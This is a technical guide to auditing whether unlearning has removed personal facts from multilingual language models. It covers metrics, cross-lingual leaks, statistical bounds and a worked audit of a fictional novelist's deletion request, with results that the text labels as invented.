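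Xiang and colleagues used entailment instead, because it compares meanings and works across languages. Requiring the reply and the right answer to imply each other can still be too strict. If the right answer is "She was born in Gdynia," the reply "She was born in Gdynia, above her father's bakery" reveals the birthplace but fails because the right answer doesn't imply the bakery. "She was born in Poland" reveals part of the birthplace but fails because it doesn't imply Gdynia. The scorer is also a model with its own weaknesses in each language, so a gap of a few points between two languages may come from the scorer.

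### TOFU's forget quality

For each question, TOFU divides the average likelihood of several wrong answers by the likelihood of a correct one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the spread of these ratios in the unlearned model with their spread in the reference model. The test finds $D$, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For $n$ questions, and as long as the result is small, the p-value is roughly

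$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

A gap of 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.04 with TOFU's largest forget set (400 questions), but the full formula gives 0.99 with the smallest (40 questions). A developer can therefore turn a failure into a pass by testing fewer questions.

The test is also poor at detecting a few surviving facts. Suppose an auditor uses the set of 400 questions, as Lizzo and Heck did, and accepts any p-value above 0.1. If a model matched the reference exactly on 366 questions and had forgotten nothing about the other 34, $D$ would be at most 34/400, or 0.085. The p-value would then be at least 0.11, so the model would pass. Forget quality can show that two models differ overall, but checking whether one person's birthplace was removed requires a separate result for that fact.

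### Extraction strength

To measure extraction strength, the auditor gives the model the question and the start of the right answer, then lengthens that start until the model produces the rest exactly. The score is the share of the answer that the model supplied. If the model needs "Nora Velling" before it continues "was born in Gdynia", it has supplied four of the six words and scores 0.67.

Dorna and colleagues compared measures on more than 450 models. They checked whether each measure could distinguish models trained on the forget set from models trained without it, and whether its result stayed stable after changes such as quantization. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, while likelihood and ROUGE were only moderately reliable. *Measuring the Depth* repeated the comparison with 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. Extraction strength distinguished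 the two groups with an AUROC of 0.891, but the paper's own measure, which intervenes on the model's internal activity, ranked first.

Word order makes extraction strength hard to compare across languages. In English the town comes last, so a model without the fact can't finish the sentence correctly. In Turkish the verb comes last, as in "Nora Velling Gdynia'da doğdu". Given the words up to the town, a model can add "doğdu" (was born) from ordinary Turkish alone, so it scores at least 0.25 even without the fact. The reference model's score in the same language shows how much to subtract. The measure also doesn't count correct answers that are worded differently or given in another language.

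### Answers scored by a judge

A language model acting as judge can accept a correct answer in any wording. Skow and colleagues split each correct answer into separate facts and had Qwen3.5-27B decide whether the reply revealed each one fully, partly or not at all. The judge separately flagged gibberish and replies in the wrong language, but still counted any facts they revealed.

The researchers compared the judge with a human rater on 192 facts. The two agreed on 94.7% of decisions about full disclosure, and the judge's rate of full disclosure was 4.1 percentage points lower than the human's. For full and partial disclosure combined, the judge's rate was 11.4 points lower, so published figures for partial disclosure may be too low. The comparison used only one rater, and the replies came from a model with 1 billion weights, smaller than those in the main experiments.

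Judged answers and extraction strength can also rank models differently. After unlearning in the languages that COVER chose, Llama had a lower extraction strength than Qwen (0.194 against 0.222) but revealed facts in full about as often (25.7% against 25.2%). A judge scores only what the model wrote, so the auditor also needs to measure likelihood to detect an answer that has fallen just below the model's first choice.

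### The right answer in the wrong language

Suppose someone asks in English where Velling was born, and the model gives the correct answer, Gdynia, in Chinese. Exact match and ROUGE would count this as forgetting.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found this on a large scale. They trained Qwen2-7B on facts about 40 invented people in five languages until it recalled the facts almost perfectly, then made it unlearn some of the people in English. To measure the mixing, they defined the N-gram-based Language-Mix score, or N-Mix. They detect the language of every run of three, four, five and six words in a reply, calculate the percentage of runs of each length that aren't in the language of the question, and average the four percentages. Scores range from about 0 for a reply entirely in the language of the question to about 100 for one entirely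 in another language.

These are the results after unlearning with gradient difference:

| Question in | ROUGE, unlearned facts | ROUGE, retained facts | Judged right, unlearned facts | Judged right, retained facts | N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 96 |
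| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0 |

The model was answering almost every question in Chinese, and it still got over 90% of the retained facts right. Judging by ROUGE alone, it appeared to have lost everything except its Chinese.

Llama 3.1 had an N-Mix of 99 on English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish, but 9 on German questions and under 1 in the other three languages. Llama 2, which had little training outside English, hardly mixed languages. Hwang and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes the English words less likely, so a multilingual model uses equivalent words from other languages instead. When the forget set covered all five languages, the average N-Mix fell below 1 for both Qwen2 and Llama 3.1.

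The scale of the mixing is clear, but the judged scores are rough. The scores on unlearned facts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests a forget set of two people with seven questions each. Some answers were easy to guess, since gender had two possible values and religion and education had three each. Guessing at random from the lists of possible values would get about 20% right, so Qwen2's average of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the knowledge remained.

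Language mixing was less common in other experiments. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in three of the six languages in which the models had learned them, and the judge flagged 6.5% to 12.9% of replies as in the wrong language.

A single foreign word can make a measure inaccurate. In *μ²-Bench*, one model should have answered an English question with "wolves", but after unlearning it preferred the Spanish "lobos". The likelihood of the expected answer also falls in such a case, so measuring likelihood doesn't solve the problem. N-Mix might barely change, because most runs of words are still English. Names cause the opposite error, where a measure reports confusion that isn't there. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) describes two alternatives, the share of words in the right language and the share of sentences with at least 90% of their words in it, but warns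 that neither can tell real confusion from names, numerals and loanwords. A Russian reply with "Gdynia" in Latin letters may count as mixed, but it fully reveals the birthplace. The safest procedure is to judge the content in any language and record the language separately.

### Facts the model could never state, and bad translations

A low score after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if the score was higher before. *μ²-Bench* trained Qwen on facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and also tested it in four held-out languages. After NPO unlearning of 1% of the people, Qwen answered 5.0% of the questions in the held-out languages correctly. It had answered only 26.9% correctly before, so the 5.0% alone makes the removal look more complete than it was.

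Skow and colleagues therefore include a language in some comparisons only if the trained model's likelihood was at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the reference model's. Under a similar rule that compares the trained model with the model before fine-tuning, about 65% of the other languages qualified for Aya and Qwen, but only 30% for Llama. An auditor should also apply such a filter to individual facts, because the model may know a few facts well even in a language where its average is poor.

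Translation errors can also look like forgetting. If an auditor mistranslates "Where was Nora Velling born?" into Russian as "Where did Nora Velling give birth?", the model's failure to answer "Gdynia" doesn't show whether unlearning removed the fact. Running the same Russian question before unlearning usually reveals the error, because the model fails then too. This check doesn't work if the auditor translates a new set of questions after unlearning.

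Hwang and colleagues checked the *μ²-Bench* translations by translating them back into English, and acknowledge that no native speakers reviewed them. Back-translation can miss errors because a good translator can turn a clumsy question into a correct English one. Skow and colleagues combined several automatic checks and excluded four languages, including Fon and Tosk Albanian, from fine-tuning. On one check, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed in 19 languages. A human reader needs to review the pairs in those languages before anyone interprets a poor score.

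Some datasets avoid errors in names by leaving every name in Latin letters. This keeps the person's identity clear, but a Russian user would probably type "Нора Веллинг", and a test without Cyrillic names would not cover that request.

### Facts that survive in only one language

Even accurate scores for each language can hide how many facts survive. Suppose the model should have lost four facts about Velling, and the auditor gets these invented results:

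| Fact | English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | wrong | wrong | right |
| Birth year | wrong | right | wrong |
| Occupation | right | wrong | wrong |
| First novel | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model gets 25% of the facts about the woman right in each language, but a different 25% each time, so someone who tries all three languages can recover 75%. If it had kept only her occupation in all three, it would still score 25% in each language, but trying all three would recover only 25%.

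Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two measures that follow each fact across languages. The Knowledge Persistence Score takes the forget-set facts that the model gets wrong in one language, $l_1$, and finds the share that it gets right in another, $l_2$. It then averages this share over a set $L$ of comparison languages:

$$\text{KPS}(l_1,L)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l_2\in L}\frac{\text{facts wrong in } l_1 \text{ and right in } l_2}{\text{facts wrong in } l_1}$$

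Three facts in the table are wrong in English. One of them is right in German and one in Russian, so the score is (1/3 + 1/3)/2, or 0.33. If the occupation had been the only fact to survive, and had survived in all three languages, the score would be 0.

The Knowledge Separability Score starts by giving each fact $i$ a forgetting score,

$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}s_{i,l}$$

where $s_{i,l}$ is either the answer's likelihood in language $l$ or, for judged answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The birthplace in the table has $S = 1 - 1/3 = 0.67$, and the first novel has $S = 1$. The final score is the chance that a randomly chosen forget fact has a higher $S$ than a randomly chosen retained one, with 0.5 for no separation.

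The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,800 invented facts in eight languages, then unlearned some of them in all eight. When the forget set held 1% of the facts, NPO reached a separability by likelihood of 0.99 in the eight languages, but only 0.70 in Spanish and Afrikaans, which had been held out. The persistence score for the eight languages was 0.15, which means that of the facts the model got wrong in a given language, it could on average still state about one in seven in another. The score rose to 0.37 when the forget set held 3% of the facts and was 0.31 at 5%.

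A second version of separability, based on precision and recall, shows whether damaged retained facts are mixed in with the forgotten ones. Pruning, which removes parts of the model, scored 0.91 on the ordinary version but 0.12 on this one, where NPO scored 0.88. The 1% forget set has 38 facts and the retain set has 3,762, so if even a small share of the retained facts are damaged, they can outnumber the whole forget set.

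Separability can be high even when facts survive. The four facts in the table would give a perfect score of 1 if the model got every retained fact right in all three languages, although three of the four survive. Persistence has a different weakness, because it counts a fact as forgotten in Tamil even if the model could never state it in Tamil. That may be one reason the scores were much higher starting from Tamil (up to 0.44) than from English (at most 0.17).

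For a deletion request, the auditor should also report the share of facts that the model gets right in at least one language. Guessing inflates this figure more as the number of languages grows. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing a fact correctly in each of ten languages would get about 40% of the facts right in at least one language, so the auditor should run the same test on the reference model.

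### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Skow and colleagues stop each method at the same level of forgetting in the source languages, which are the languages in the forget set. Otherwise, a method that had barely started to remove the facts would leave them intact in every language, and the test would reveal little about how well its forgetting spreads. Progress in a language is 1 minus its residual access, and they use the first checkpoint where progress averages at least 0.95 across the source languages and is at least 0.90 in each. The minimum prevents strong forgetting in English from hiding weak forgetting in Hindi. For example, three languages at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88 average 0.95, but training continues because the third is below 0.90.

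*μ²-Bench* instead tunes each method until the likelihood of retained answers falls to 90% of its original value. This is a fair way to measure how much forgetting each method achieves for a fixed amount of damage, but it doesn't isolate how well forgetting spreads to other languages.

Hwang and colleagues conclude from *μ²-Bench* that LingTea's advantage is greater in held-out languages. In one of Gemma's tests with 3% of the people, gradient ascent left a likelihood of 93% in the training languages, while LingTea left 50%. LingTea naturally also left less in the held-out languages, at 28% compared with 54%. In two other tests of Gemma, NPO and LingTea happened to reach similar levels in the training languages, which makes the comparison fairer:

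| Training languages | Method | Likelihood left, training languages | Likelihood left, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script | NPO | 47.9% | 26.1% |
| Latin script | LingTea | 45.3% | 25.9% |
| Other scripts | NPO | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| Other scripts | LingTea | 54.2% | 16.9% |

LingTea's forgetting spread much further in the second case and no further in the first, so the general conclusion is too strong.

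Matched stopping also has limits. It needs a reference model, and models with equal likelihoods can still write very different answers, as the first results from Gemma and Qwen showed. Methods can also overshoot between checkpoints, as RMU did slightly in the 174-language test.

### The average and the worst language

Residual access averaged over languages can look perfect because overshooting in one language cancels what remains in another, as happened with gradient difference in the 174-language test. Values of −0.4 in German and 0.4 in Russian average to zero. Setting negative values to zero before averaging gives 0.2, which better reflects what a user could recover. The negative values still belong in a separate column.

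The worst language matters most for a deletion request, because anyone looking for Velling's birthplace can choose the language. But the maximum of many noisy measurements is biased upwards. If 100 languages all had a true residual access of 0.10, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.10, the highest measurement would typically be about 0.35. The auditor can correct for this by using half of the facts to find the worst language and the other half to measure it. With only one fact, the auditor can use several rewordings in place of the second half, though they aren't independent. Reporting how many languages exceed a fixed limit, such as 0.10, also shows whether the worst case is isolated.

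### When nobody can train a reference model

For a fact from a model's main training data, the auditor can usually only estimate how likely the model would be to answer "Gdynia" without having learned it, and every estimate relies on an assumption:

| Substitute | What the auditor does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown people | Asks the same model about invented novelists with similar names | The names give the same clues as Velling's |
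| Newer facts | Tests facts from after the end of training | They are as easy to guess as the older ones |
| Earlier model | Tests a version from before the fact entered the data | It is as good at guessing, and at the language |
| Smaller model | Trains one without any statement of the fact | Guessing hardly changes with size |
| Planted facts | Fine-tunes on invented people, with a reference model that lacks them, then unlearns them | They are as hard to remove as facts from the main training |

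The assumption about planted facts is the weakest, because facts that appear more often in a model's training data tend to be harder to unlearn. Planted facts can show that a method fails, but a method that works on them may still fail on Velling. A less obvious problem is that the earlier model may be poor at Russian. It would then give "Гдыня" a very low likelihood for that reason alone, and the unlearned model would seem to retain more than it does.

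The easiest substitute is a set of people the model has never seen. *μ²-Bench* keeps 50 of its 250 invented people out of all training and measures how well likelihoods separate them from the forgotten people. The AUROC is about 0.5 if the model treats both groups alike. The groups are comparable because all 250 people came from the same lists of names and attributes, whereas a real novelist has a nationality, parents and books that may point to the answer. The benchmark also compares this result with that of a reference model, but the match is imperfect because the reference model learned about the retained people in the held-out languages too, while the models under test learned only in the training languages.

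No estimate of the contribution from guessing is exact, so the auditor should try at least two and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the likelihood of "Gdynia" as a novelist's birthplace was 0.90 before unlearning and is 0.14 now. If the guessing estimate based on invented novelists is 0.12, residual access is (0.14 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12), or about 0.03. If the estimate based on an earlier model is 0.05, residual access is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.11. If the limit on residual access is 0.05, the removal passes only with the first estimate, so the auditor should report both figures and can't yet call the birthplace removed.

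## A worked audit of one removal

Suppose Nora Velling now asks the developer to remove 20 facts about her life, from her birthplace to her first employer. The search finds five documents that each state all 20 facts, in the same forms as before. The model learned the facts during fine-tuning on the developer's own archive, so the developer can make a reference model just by repeating that run without the five documents. The developer uses English prose to make the model unlearn the facts, then gives the model to an auditor.

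All the numbers about Velling below are invented. They include one example of each common problem and don't predict how a real removal would turn out.

### Building the test set

The auditor starts with English and Russian, the languages in which the search found statements. The auditor writes the Russian questions in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, because changing the script can be enough to recover a fact. The auditor then tests German and Polish, because the model is fluent in both, although the search found nothing in either, and includes Nepali to cover a third script.

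A language is worth testing only if the model can use it. On Belebele, a multilingual reading test, Skow and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 91.4% in English, 88.7% in German, 85.0% in Russian, 83.4% in Polish and 64.9% in Nepali, but 28.1% in Hausa. Guessing gives 25%, so a Hausa test of such a model would probably show no trace of the fact even if the developer had removed nothing.

The auditor uses five formats in English: a question, an unfinished sentence, a triple without its object, a table row under its heading, and a dictionary that stops after a key such as `"birthplace":`. None of the 20 facts can be guessed from Velling's name.

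Every question also has a version for each of two other novelists. Tomas Breck is in the archive in the same five forms, and the model should still answer questions about him correctly. Ida Morska is in none of the training data, so the made-up answers about her show how much probability the model assigns to a plausible answer about someone absent from that data.

The questions about Breck have to cover every language. When Shao and colleagues used NPO to unlearn facts in Arabic only, testing only in Arabic would have missed most of the damage. The score on retained facts was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages.

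Before looking at any results, the auditor sets the limit for residual access at 0.10. The likelihoods cover only the words that name the object, and a judge separately counts correct answers in any language.

### The results

| Test | Before | Reference | After | Residual access | Right answers after, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| English unfinished sentence | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0 |
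| English triple | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| English table row | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1 |
| English dictionary | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Russian question, Cyrillic | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Russian question, Latin letters | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Russian unfinished sentence, Cyrillic | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 14 |
| German question | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 9 |
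| Polish question | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 9 |
| Nepali question, Nepali answer | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | (−1.00) | 0 |
| Nepali question, Russian answer | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 6 |

For the dictionary, residual access is (0.63 − 0.10)/(0.88 − 0.10), or 0.68. The reference model gave nine right answers in Polish and none on the other tests. The unlearned model still got at least 17 of 20 right about Breck on every test except the one with Nepali answers.

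### Reading the table

The auditor first checks the English question and the unfinished sentence because they are closest to the forget set. In this audit, the results of both tests changed a lot. If they hadn't, the auditor could have learned little from leaks elsewhere about how far the forgetting spread. Unlearning can fail even in English. In one set of English-only gradient ascent runs, Hwang and colleagues still found 87% to 92% exact matches on the unlearned facts in English, and at least 98% in four other languages.

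The dictionary and Russian tests clearly show real leaks. The model outputs most of the facts, the reference model outputs none, and both models answer correctly about Breck. The table row test is borderline, with one right answer and residual access just over the limit. The auditor should test that fact again in several other layouts, because even one surviving fact matters for a deletion request.

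In the German test, the judge found nine right answers, all in Russian. The likelihood of 0.04 looks like a pass because it covers only the German answer. The developer would also have missed the Russian answers by scoring word overlap with the German ones.

The Polish result is probably unreliable, because the reference model seems to have trained on a Polish text about Velling that the search missed. It gives Velling's answers a likelihood of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for Morska's. The names and questions are similar, so guessing probably doesn't explain the difference. The unlearned model scores almost the same as the reference model, which would otherwise count as another pass.

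With Nepali answers, the trained model scored only 0.01 above the reference before unlearning. This is below the minimum Skow and colleagues set for including a language, so the −1.00 is meaningless. Nepali still can't be ignored, because a model asked in one language may be able to answer in another, as Xiang and colleagues found. Here, asking in Nepali for a Russian answer recovered six facts.

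On unfinished English sentences, the unlearned model assigns Velling's answers a likelihood of 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the reference model. It assigns Morska's answers 0.10, so the drop is specific to Velling. The low likelihood doesn't reveal the removed facts, but someone who compared the model's likelihoods for Velling and a stranger could tell that the developer had tried to remove something.

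### What 20 clean answers can show

The model gave no right answers on three English tests of 20 questions each. If it leaks at a true rate $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of 20 clean answers is $(1-p)^{20}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

So a clean result on 20 questions still allows a leak rate of about 14%. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes

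$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

or 299 clean questions. A quick approximation for $n$ clean questions is $3/n$. Surgeons have the same problem with an operation that hasn't yet harmed anyone, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* advises them to look at the interval from zero up to its upper limit instead of assuming that the operation is safe.

The usual error formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero when every answer is clean, so it is no help here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it also does badly in less extreme cases. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact method, on which the 14% is based, somewhat too cautious.

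The 14% is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as the best estimate. If the developer expects 1,000 people to ask about Velling and plans for 140 leaks, the plan is probably far too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using upper bounds this way in later calculations. They prefer priors based on existing knowledge, which here could include results from earlier removals, because priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 20 clean answers, one common neutral prior gives an average leak rate of 4.5% and another gives 2.4%.

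All this assumes one answer per question, but chat models usually choose their words partly at random. If 2% of the answers to a question contain "Gdynia", one sample will almost always look clean, but 50 samples have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of revealing the town. *Leak@k* (2025) therefore samples several answers to each question and scores the one that leaks most. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the exact method to bound the chance that the next sampled answer to a question leaks. For Velling's birthplace, 299 clean samples would lower that bound to 1%, but only for the wording and sampling settings tested.

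### Questions about one author are not independent

Rewording each of the 20 facts in 15 ways gives 300 questions, but not 300 independent ones. If the model has lost her birthplace, it will probably fail on most of the wordings. Suppose results for two wordings of the same fact have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 questions are then worth about

$$\frac{300}{1+(15-1)\times 0.3}\approx 58$$

independent ones, and the upper limit is about 5% instead of 1%. The auditor has to take the correlation from a test with some leaks, since clean results contain no variation from which to estimate it.

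Translations raise the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats all versions of a question as one cluster. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in several languages, this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

The standard error formula can't correct for all the questions being about Velling. It adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, and with only one cluster they sum to zero, so the standard error would be zero. The audit can support conclusions about Velling, but testing how well the method works on other authors would require many authors. Skow and colleagues covered 20 authors in their Hindi experiment and resampled whole authors to calculate their error margins.

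Comparing the two models fact by fact, as Miller recommends, makes better use of a small test. On the English triple, the unlearned model's likelihood is on average 0.04 above the reference. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the facts, the 95% interval for residual access runs from −0.02 to 0.13. The measured value of 0.05 is under the limit of 0.10, but the true value may be above it. Velling asked about only 20 facts, and would need about 80 independent ones to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10 four times out of five, according to Miller's sample-size formula. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such paired and clustered comparisons.

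### Testing 174 languages

If the auditor tested all 174 languages and scripts in the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor at the 5% significance level, and nothing had leaked, about nine would still appear to leak (174 × 0.05 = 8.7). The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

To get a p-value for one language, the auditor can count the facts that only one of the two models states. If the unlearned model were no better than the reference, each such fact would be equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all $k$ of them come from the unlearned model is then $1/2^k$:

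| Number of tests | Highest p-value that counts as a leak | Facts needed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 8 |
| 174 | 0.00029 | 12 |

The correction prevents false alarms but also hides real leaks. With 12 tests, the seven right answers to Russian questions in Latin letters would no longer count as significant, although the facts are hard to guess and the reference model got none of them. For a deletion request, missing a leak is usually worse than investigating a false alarm. It is better to flag languages at the uncorrected 5% level and test those again with new questions. If the new questions are independent of the old ones, fewer than one of the nine false alarms should remain.

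### Wording the verdict

The verdict should name the model version, the tests and the sampling settings. Lizzo and Heck found that the way forgetting spreads between languages varied from one model family to another, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor. The table permits this:

The removal failed. The model still produced 15 of the 20 facts in reply to Russian questions written in Cyrillic, and 12 when it completed a Python dictionary with English keys. The reference model produced none in either test. The model also produced nine facts when it answered German questions in Russian. It produced none in response to English questions, unfinished sentences and triples, but the leak rate for each kind of request could still be as high as 14%. The Polish result is invalid because the reference model appears to contain some of the facts. The test with Nepali answers could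 not have detected a leak.

Even if the model had passed every test, the auditor could write only "We found no leak on these tests", not that the model had forgotten Velling. The auditor would also have to give the upper limit and list what the tests left out.

### The next action

The developer should search the data again before any further unlearning. The nine facts that the reference model produced in Polish and the Polish forms of the names are good search terms. It also helps to test the base model from before fine-tuning on the Polish questions. If its answers contain the nine facts, they come from its main training data, and cleaning the archive won't remove them. If not, the text that the earlier search missed is probably in the archive. Once the developer has found and removed it, the auditor needs a new reference model and must recalculate every value in the table.

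If the developer unlearns again, the forget set should include Russian in both scripts, Polish and the dictionary, with matching retain examples about Breck. Similar languages may not be an adequate substitute for Russian. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, unlearning Aya 23 in Spanish gave a forget quality of 0.272 in Spanish, compared with 0.165 when Spanish was the only language left out. The next audit needs new wordings and at least one new format, such as a spreadsheet formula, because the model will have been trained on the dictionary.

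Filtering and retraining is the better choice if the model still leaks the facts in the second round, or if each repair uncovers another route. It may already be the better choice in this example. If the base model doesn't know the facts, the new reference model is already filtered and retrained, and the developer could release it instead of repairing the old one. The developer loses that option if the facts come from the main training data, because repeating that run may cost millions.
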